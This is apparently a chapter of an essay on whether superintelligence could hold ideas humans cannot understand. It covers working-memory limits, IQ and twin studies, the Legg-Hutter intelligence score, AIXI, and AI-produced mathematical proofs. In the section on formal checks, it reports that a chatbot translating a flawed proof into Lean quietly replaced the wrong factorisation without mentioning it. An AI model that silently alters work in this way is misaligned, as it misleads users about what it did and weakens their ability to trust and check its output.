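Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tried to measure this capacity in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They needed a task that people couldn't break into easier pieces, so they chose statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others.

Suppose customers prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. This is a two-way interaction. If this difference between chocolate and carrot cakes is larger when the cakes are iced than when they are plain, the interaction is three-way. A fourth variable, such as whether the cakes are rich or low-fat, could change how much the icing matters.

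The researchers tested 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with such data. Participants looked at bar charts and completed a written description of the interaction each chart showed. With two values for each variable, a two-way interaction needs 4 bars, a three-way 8, a four-way 16 and a five-way 32. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four. With five variables, people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a relation between four variables is about the most a person can process at once.

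The exact number of variables people can handle is uncertain, since the experiment was small and used one unusual task, and a chart with 32 bars is hard to read for other reasons too. Still, experienced researchers failed at a problem with only five variables, and a computer could easily handle fifty.

People often get around such limits by chunking, or treating several things as one. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described an extreme case in 1980. An undergraduate could at first repeat about 7 random digits, and after more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a nearly world-record time for the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about 6, so the practice had given him better chunks for digits without changing his underlying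 capacity.

Chunking has a drawback, which Halford and other colleagues had described in earlier work. A driver can treat speed, which combines distance and time, as a single variable, but then she can't see how a change in distance would affect it. To work that out, she has to unpack the chunk, and its parts take up space in her mind again. Chunking therefore works best when the parts of a chunk don't interact much with anything outside it.

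Working on paper removes more of the limit. To find the size of the five-way interaction, a person can write down the heights of the 32 bars, put a plus or minus sign in front of each according to a simple rule, and add them up. No step involves more than two numbers. More generally, a person can break any calculation on a fixed number of on-off variables into steps that each have two inputs and one output.

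However, the number of components can be enormous. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that almost every rule for turning *n* on-off inputs into a yes or no needs roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* components, which is more than 20 trillion for 50 inputs. Most of these rules have no pattern, so no mind could explain them. A faster machine would only have a longer list of answers.

In between, there may be theories that are short and natural for a mind that can consider fifty variables together but take a person a million pages of small steps, though nobody has found one. A person could check each step of such a theory without ever understanding the whole, which would be imaginative closure without representational closure. Deutsch would expect someone to find a better way to express the theory eventually, as people have with many difficult theories, but neither chunking nor working on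 paper guarantees that a better way exists.

### Differences among people

If all people are universal explainers, then anyone without serious brain damage should be able to learn what the cleverest person knows. Patel challenged Deutsch on this by citing the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level. He said these people couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

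Deutsch answered that a problem affecting so many people must be in their software. Some of his relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He said that a person who thinks mainly in terms of pride and fear would have to learn much of a new culture before quantum computing made sense. Patel found it suspicious that the same people also had lower test scores and worse-paid jobs, since nobody would choose that. Deutsch replied that societies build their institutions around the skills of educated people, so lacking one skill can put someone at a disadvantage almost everywhere.

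The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel's description suggests. Its report, *Adult Literacy in America* (1993), says that many people at the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip. A quarter of the group were immigrants who may have just been learning English, and 62 per cent had left school before finishing. In a 2018 analysis of data from more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. The survey scores don't show that people in the lowest group couldn't learn quantum computing, though none of this evidence proves that all of them could.

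Patel next cited identical twins adopted by different families, saying that their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, nearly the same as when one person takes the test twice. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help.) Deutsch answered that researchers can control for only a few of the infinitely many possible causes. Perhaps parents respond unconsciously to something in a child's appearance, and this affects the child's IQ. Identical twins would then have similar scores because they look alike. Patel objected that parents would have to detect a trait that no researcher has identified. Deutsch said that parents process a lot of information about their children without knowing it.

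Patel's figure is at the upper end of the usual estimates, which run from about 0.7 to 0.8. Larger studies of twins raised together also find substantial genetic influence. In 2010, Claire Haworth and colleagues combined data on 11,000 twin pairs from four countries and estimated that genetic differences accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 9, 55 per cent at 12 and 66 per cent at 17.

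In 2013, Nancy Segal tested something close to Deutsch's suggestion about appearance. She studied 23 pairs of unrelated people who looked strikingly alike and found almost no similarity in personality within the pairs. She measured personality rather than IQ, so this isn't a direct test, but it doesn't support the idea that looking alike leads people to develop similar minds.

Environment also matters. In 2025, Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant reanalysed published data on 87 pairs of separated twins. Twins with similar schooling differed by about 6 IQ points on average, and those with very different schooling by about 15, although the second group had only ten pairs. Adoption agencies tend to choose stable, fairly comfortable homes, so separated twins rarely experience the full range of environments.

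Patel also mentioned that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. A 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation for brain volume at 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Deutsch's general reply, that correlations are everywhere, is inadequate here because researchers have found this correlation in many samples, and it is in the direction that a hardware theory predicts.

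Twin research therefore makes it hard to believe that differences in IQ are mostly a matter of choice. It doesn't refute the claim about range, because IQ tests measure performance, usually under a time limit. Deutsch also accepts that genes can affect the mind's software, and that what people are born with can change. A child might inherit a strong liking for puzzles, spend thousands of hours on them, and become much better at tests than a sibling with the same range.

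Deutsch's view runs into difficulty at the lower end of human ability. He accepts that some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do what an ape can, and he told Patel that near the borderline there is "not that much difference" between hardware and software problems. Yet if the ability to explain is all or nothing, some small difference in a brain must separate people who could eventually understand everything from people who can't explain anything. Measured ability varies gradually across that range, and nobody has found the point where the change occurs.

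### Ideas that no human could be taught

Some critics of superintelligence suggest replacing the word with "super-equipped intelligence", because they see the advantages researchers usually list, such as speed, memory and shared knowledge, as better equipment for the same kind of thinking.

This fairly describes most definitions of superintelligence, which require only a difference in degree, but it doesn't rule out a difference in kind. To rule that out, the critics need a further argument. One version starts from a list of eight ways any system can deal with incomplete information, scarce resources or conflicting demands. A mind that uses all eight as well as possible supposedly has nothing left to add.

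Even if the list is complete, it doesn't show that humans can understand every explanation. A dog also has to deal with incomplete information and conflicting demands, so it must use some of the same eight methods. Yet it can't understand prime numbers, and the argument includes no account of which methods it lacks. We could also know all of a mind's basic operations and still know little about what it can build from them. Every computer program, whether it sorts names or plays chess, consists of the same few simple operations.

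The critics also argue that if a machine produced something no human could be taught to understand, even with unlimited time, that output wouldn't be intelligent and might only be noise. In their view, a mathematician whose proof no colleague could follow hasn't produced a superior proof, because a proof has to communicate something.

This begs the question, because the test defines intelligence as requiring understanding that humans can share, and the dispute is about whether there could be understanding that they can't. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could dismiss Euclidean geometry as noise.

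People can also tell an output from noise without understanding it. A proof-checking program can confirm that every line of a proof follows from earlier lines, even if nobody sees why the theorem is true. If a machine kept designing medicines that cured patients, or kept predicting earthquakes to the hour, it would be absurd to call its output noise just because nobody understood the reasons behind it.

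The test is still reasonable as a warning that a machine's results alone wouldn't prove it understood something people couldn't, since successful predictions aren't explanations by Deutsch's definition. The machine's makers would have to look for an explanation behind the results and try to teach it to people, as researchers have done by [teaching chess players concepts from a chess program]. If the teaching worked, that would show people could understand the explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the teaching might have been bad, the pupils might have needed much more time, or the machine might have had no explanation to give.

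## Measuring intelligence on a single scale

Most definitions of superintelligence compare it with human intelligence, so they don't indicate how far intelligence could exceed the human level. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't mention people. They compared definitions by psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this definition into a formula.

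### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from its task. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch to two.

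The score adds up how well an agent does on every such task:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a task. Legg and Hutter include every task that a computer program could set, even if chance affects the outcome.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect from the task. It lies between 0 and 1.
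- K(μ) is the task's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the task's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means "add up over all tasks", and Υ is the resulting score.

Suppose there were only three tasks, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3, and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that earned the full reward on the first task and nothing on the others would score 0.5. An agent that earned nothing on the first task and the full reward on the other two would score 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so it would rank lower despite solving more tasks.

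Legg and Hutter couldn't give all tasks equal weight, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite. They gave simpler tasks more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

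The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score, because it can do only one task and that task is fairly complex. A simple program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it could exploit easy patterns in a great many tasks. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

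### AIXI and the top of the scale

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable task as a hypothesis about its situation and starts by assigning higher probabilities to simpler ones. In the three-task example, AIXI would at first give the first task twice the probability of the second. After each observation, it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. Then it evaluates every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses.

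No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity of every task. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of something, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running after a billion years, and Turing's work implies that no general method can determine which will ever finish. Even without this obstacle, a computer couldn't work through all the possible futures in any reasonable time.

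Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. The score itself is also hard to measure. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that a practical test is difficult to build because a computer can only get closer and closer to the score. One approach would be to generate programs at random, use each as a test, and weight the results by the programs' length.

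AIXI has the highest possible score on this scale, and no computable agent can reach it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every agent scores more than 0 and less than 1, because some tasks give the full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any. They also prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A programmer could in principle store AIXI's choices in a table covering so many turns that later rewards would count for too little to affect the score much.

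So for every possible machine, another possible machine has a higher score. On this scale there can be no most intelligent machine, just as there is no largest whole number, but the idea of a machine far more intelligent than any human doesn't have this problem. The formula also doesn't change at human level. Genewein and colleagues place AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuum, where ASI is a region between AGI and AIXI, the unreachable top.

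This is good evidence that superintelligence can be defined without contradiction. It has little bearing on Deutsch's claim about understanding, because the score depends only on rewards. An agent that looked up AIXI's choices in a table could get close to the highest possible score without being able to explain anything.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. With an interpreter, a universal computer can run programs written for any other, so changing the reference machine alters a task's complexity by at most the interpreter's length. Ten extra bits hardly matter for a billion-bit file, but they make a task's weight in the Legg-Hutter score about a thousand times smaller.

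In the three-task example, another reference machine might reverse the complexities, so that the first task has a complexity of 3 and the third a complexity of 1. The agent that solves only the first task now scores 0.125 instead of 0.5, and the agent that solves the other two scores 0.75 instead of 0.375. The agent that had the lower score now scores six times as high as the other, although neither agent has changed.

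Leike and Hutter prove that changing the reference machine can shift a program's score by almost the full range of the scale. For any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores very close to the maximum. They also show that an AIXI built from one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

One of their constructions gives AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior. From the start, this AIXI considers it very likely that any departure from a certain routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, the agent never departs from it, and so never learns that this belief is false. Suppose the task is to predict a series of 0s and 1s, and the routine gets one in three right. The dogmatic AIXI will stick to that routine and do worse than someone guessing at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement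 Learning* (2016) describes another bad choice, which stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

One objection is that these reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They recommended a simple machine and expected the choice to matter little when comparing highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines look unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If a machine counted as natural whenever a short interpreter connected it to some standard machine, somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

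Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training systems on as much data as possible from sources that people care about, which would give the systems starting assumptions suited to this world. They use the score as a guide to what intelligence means across more and more tasks, and don't try to put a number on AGI or ASI.

Another reply is that the weights affect the ranking only when each agent is better than the other at some task. An agent that solved all three tasks in the example would score 0.875 on either machine and beat both rivals. If an AI is better than people at everything, it ranks above them however much each task counts.

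However, no agent can be better than another at everything computable. Leike and Hutter show that for any agent, someone could design a task that rewards exactly what that agent would do and punishes any rival for doing something else. If a task rewarded only pressing the left button first, a person who did that would beat a superintelligence that started with the right one. A coherent definition of superintelligence therefore has to leave out some tasks. Bostrom's requires superiority in virtually all domains that people care about, and the definition from Genewein and colleagues has a similar restriction.

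Restricting the tasks also avoids the problem that skill at complex tasks barely changes the score. If the shortest description of chess takes 300 bits, perfect play adds at most 2<sup>−300</sup> to an agent's score, or about one part in 10<sup>90</sup>. A million professions of the same complexity would together add less than one part in 10<sup>84</sup>. A machine could outperform people in all of them and have almost the same score as a person, unless its skills also helped with other tasks. The formula supports the idea of a continuum but is a poor measure of how far apart AGI and ASI are.

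Whether agents' scores form a continuum also depends on the weights given to tasks. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a task in which the first action determines all later rewards. Every agent then scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others. Critics often use these theorems against the idea of general intelligence.

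The same idea applies to prediction. After the series 0 1 0 1, one forecaster expects the pattern to continue with 0, and another expects it to break with 1. Only two five-digit series of 0s and 1s start this way, and each forecaster is right about one of them. If both series are equally likely, the first forecaster has no advantage, and no amount of experience with earlier patterns would help.

But this is a world in which learning is useless. By the same reasoning, a doctor would do no better than someone who picked treatments at random, and a person would have no advantage over a dog. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. For example, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a thousand 0s and 1s have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The problems people face do have patterns. The sun rises every day, similar illnesses respond to similar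 drugs, and the same laws of physics apply in every laboratory.

One method can be better on average when some problems count more than others. AIXI has an advantage because simple tasks get extra weight. A superintelligence could also benefit from unequal weighting if it were better than people at finding the patterns that actually occur. The theorems rule out only a machine that is better on average when every possible problem counts equally, and no serious definition of superintelligence requires that.

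Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue for specialised AI. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many. In their view, the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry, because a specialist would do either job better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. A self-driving system would, however, do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

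A generalist only has to outperform people to be superintelligent, even if specialised machines may well be the best way to do many jobs. The argument from limited energy also depends on tasks having little in common, but someone who learns statistics gets better at medicine, economics and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning one task can help with another when the two share a structure, though it can also interfere. They also accept that a broad system could match the specialists by sending each job to a suitable part of itself. A company could build a superintelligence this way from thousands of specialised programs.

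Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with a specialised algorithm more fairly by giving both the same training data. A specialised algorithm might still do better on any particular set of tests, but as the set gets broader, AIXI eventually does better on average.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The December 2025 dispute between LeCun and Hassabis was partly about these theorems. The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence. He pointed out that computers have long been able to do calculus, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

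Besides comparing people to Turing machines, Hassabis wrote that it was amazing that they had invented chess, and everything else from science to the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are stronger evidence of generality than the comparison with Turing machines, because even a washing machine's chip is an approximate Turing machine, so being one doesn't imply an ability to invent things. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

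Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered Hassabis in 2026. They doubt that brains are approximately universal, but say that it wouldn't help his argument if they were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and that programmers can easily write a program that beats him.

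If this is right, it undermines AGI as a goal. A machine that matched people would have the odd mix of strengths and weaknesses that evolution gave humans, and there would be no good reason to call it general. But the argument still allows for machines that are much better than people. If the best human chess player is poor by objective standards, human play is not close to the limit, and the same may be true of subjects such as medicine and mathematics.

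LeCun and his co-authors want AI researchers to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks beyond human ability. This resembles Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It is stricter in that it covers every human task and not just virtually all of them, but looser in that the system only has to be able to learn each task and doesn't have to outperform people by a wide margin.

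They propose to measure this ability by how quickly a system learns new skills, and argue that this is more practical than testing it on an endless list of tasks. They dismiss the Legg-Hutter definition as unfeasible because no finite machine could do well on all computable tasks. But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it, though the objection would be a good one against AIXI as an engineering goal.

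Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure also needs weights. Suppose one system learns drug design in a day and engine repair in a month, while another takes a month for drug design and a day for engine repair. Which is more adaptable depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", but leave others to decide what that means. Whoever decides has to make the same kind of choice that Legg and Hutter made with their reference machine.

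### Speed and intelligence

Thinking faster doesn't raise an agent's Legg-Hutter score, because the agent and the task take turns and the formula counts turns rather than seconds. An agent does score higher if it learns from fewer observations. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out on purpose. They argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

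A human mind running a thousand times faster would make the same choices and so get the same score on this measure. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would therefore count as no more intelligent than a person, however useful it might be, and Vinge's sped-up dog would score no higher than an ordinary dog.

Speed can still improve the choices themselves if each turn has a time limit. A chess program on a faster computer examines more positions before it has to move, so it usually plays better. Without a time limit, a person with enough paper could carry out the program by hand and make the same moves, so a higher score doesn't imply a difference in kind.

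In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. The Legg-Hutter scale has one, so machines could in principle keep getting faster long after their scores had almost stopped rising.

Hutter imagines a society of digital minds living in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. The inhabitants might notice only that the physical world outside seemed to slow down. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, he predicts that the society's affairs would soon move so fast that they would be "beyond comprehension for the outsiders".

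Speed alone could make the society incomprehensible to humans, even if they could grasp all of its ideas. If it ran a million times faster than human life, it would live through about 2,700 years during one day in the outside world. People might understand every conversation in a recording of that day, but they would never catch up, because watching it at a speed they could follow would take 2,700 years.

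## What people have learned from superhuman systems

Programs already beat everyone at chess and Go, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. People have tried to learn from these machines. Deutsch's claim gains support if they can learn the ideas behind superhuman results, and loses some if machines keep producing results that nobody can explain.

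Neither outcome would settle the question. If a person learns one of a machine's ideas, that shows only that people can learn that idea, and researchers may never notice the ideas they fail to extract.

When people fail to learn from a superhuman system, the teaching may have been poor, or there may have been nothing to learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) says that a machine may be superhuman because it has more computing power, reasons in a new way about what people already know, or has knowledge they lack. If a program wins only by checking a billion positions, people have no new idea to learn from it.

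### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. This makes it a better source of unfamiliar ideas than a language model, which learns largely from human writing. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

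AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers. For example, a sum that is high whenever White has a bishop, and low otherwise, would represent the concept of having a bishop. They searched for concepts that nobody had named by looking for sums that were higher along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than along those it rejected.

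They then kept only the concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that could be taught to another AI that didn't already know them.

Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

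| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster made the natural move of a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king less safe, which later allows White to give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand, and afterwards solved two of four new ones.

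Strong players already knew about provoking pawn moves, so the new element was probably combining them with the queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero relies less than people do on rules of thumb, such as keeping valuable pieces and getting the king to safety early. They conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

The evidence for this is modest. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the second set may have been easier. The fourth player's gain came from a single puzzle. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

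The second filter is a bigger problem for testing Deutsch's claim. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI, so they were unlikely to find any that can't be taught at all. Even so, one grandmaster seems to have failed to learn a concept that involved gaining space on the board instead of hurrying to win back lost material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that such a concept may need more examples, and they gave the players only a limited time to study.

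### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that astonished him and the commentators. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined how professionals played before and after such programs appeared, using a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021.

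Professional players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and Shin and colleagues found that these novel moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to break away from tradition.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising moves. A professional who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program evaluates the moves, even without knowing why they work. The study therefore gives better evidence that people can use a machine's discoveries than that they understand them. It also shows how much a long human tradition can miss, since professionals had studied Go full-time for generations and still improved within a few years of AlphaGo's victory.

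### The Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

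The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The result doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost of the computing at $6 million to $10 million.

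The central idea is a shrinking vortex. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), in which two mathematicians at Fudan University rewrite part of the proof, explains how it works. Each time the vortex halves in width, its fastest flow slightly more than doubles in speed. The energy in its core still falls, because the core's volume shrinks to about an eighth. Each halving takes only a quarter as long as the one before. If the first took 45 seconds, the second would take about 11 and the third about 3, so infinitely many halvings would fit into one minute, and the speed would be infinite at the end of it.

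However, this vortex doesn't exactly obey the equations. An outside force could make up the difference, but the force has to stay smooth, and the difference grows without limit as the vortex shrinks. The proof therefore adds rapid pulses to the flow, which cancel almost all of the difference. The remainder fades so quickly as the breakdown approaches that a smooth force can make it up.

### What a formal check establishes

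After the agents finished, another AI model spent 17 hours writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), this check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

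A proof can make a result certain without explaining why it is true. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, proves that they total 5,050, and a computer can confirm all 99 additions. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101. This proof also shows why the total is 5,050 and how to find similar totals. The kernel would accept both proofs because it doesn't check whether a proof explains its result.

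People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. If a Lean version of the Navier-Stokes problem left out the condition that the force must be smooth, the kernel might accept a proof that didn't solve the prize problem. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the whole proof. Kallel and El Louadi, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), found that in another set of AI-written results, the statements people need to inspect make up only a small fraction of the checked code.

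A successful check also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. Without mentioning the change, the chatbot used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof of its own. Lean accepted the new proof, although the written one was still wrong.

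Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work. At one point, the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5 and a somewhat different argument. Derivatives measure how fast a quantity changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so the difference doesn't necessarily affect the final theorem. They say the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct, but they don't claim the proof is wrong.

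*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can be confident of the theorem but have to judge the written explanation themselves.

### Whether mathematicians understand the proofs

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the Navier-Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166-page paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. He expected it to help the field after "some serious re-writing".

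By the end of the month, Lei and Ren had rewritten one part in this way. They describe their version as readable and accessible, and include a new, simpler model of the flow near the vortex's centre to explain why that step works. They claim no original mathematical contribution. Their account of this one part is longer than OpenAI's entire paper. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which covers the pulses, followed in November.

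This favours Deutsch's view, because people who had only checked the steps would have found it hard to write a clearer explanation. It also suggests that the early difficulty came more from bad writing than from the limits of human minds. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had worked on a closely related problem, called the original "a terribly written paper".

Mathematicians can also build on a theorem before they understand its proof. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) starts with any smooth flow, makes a small region of it still, and inserts a miniature copy of OpenAI's vortex there. The two flows don't overlap, so neither disturbs the other, and the combined flow breaks down. To follow this construction, a mathematician needs to know that the vortex exists and is confined to a limited region, but not how OpenAI's agents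 built it.

Other results are less well understood. In October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The proof is meant to show that the theory is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another million-dollar problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

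This is a clear example of a result that experts accept without understanding why it is true. It doesn't yet show that people can't understand it, because the committee had only a few weeks and had not released the written proof to other mathematicians. OpenAI did publish its proof of the faster 3-SAT method straight away, which allowed outside specialists to simplify it.

Mathematicians also have far more to read than before. In early October, OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups of related results. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they came from about 4,000 problems the company gave its model. One result is an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but does not prove it. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who achieved even this would instantly win a Fields Medal,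 one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Only about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory*. For the rest, mathematicians must read the arguments even to check that they are correct. If machines produce proofs faster than people can study them, the share that people understand will shrink, even if people could understand any one of them.

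### Whether the ideas were new

*Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes several earlier steps by people that the Navier-Stokes proof built on. Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had used an outside force to make a fluid break down, but only with much weaker friction than in the Navier-Stokes equations. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, then used a fully smooth force to construct a breakdown in a fluid with no friction. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) dates the Lean check of their proof to 22 August, about two weeks before OpenAI finished.

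Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI had learned of their approach, though the company denies using their prompts or proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI acknowledges that they were first on the frictionless problem. Specialists had expected the Navier-Stokes problem to be solved soon, but Lei and Ren still consider OpenAI's work a major advance.

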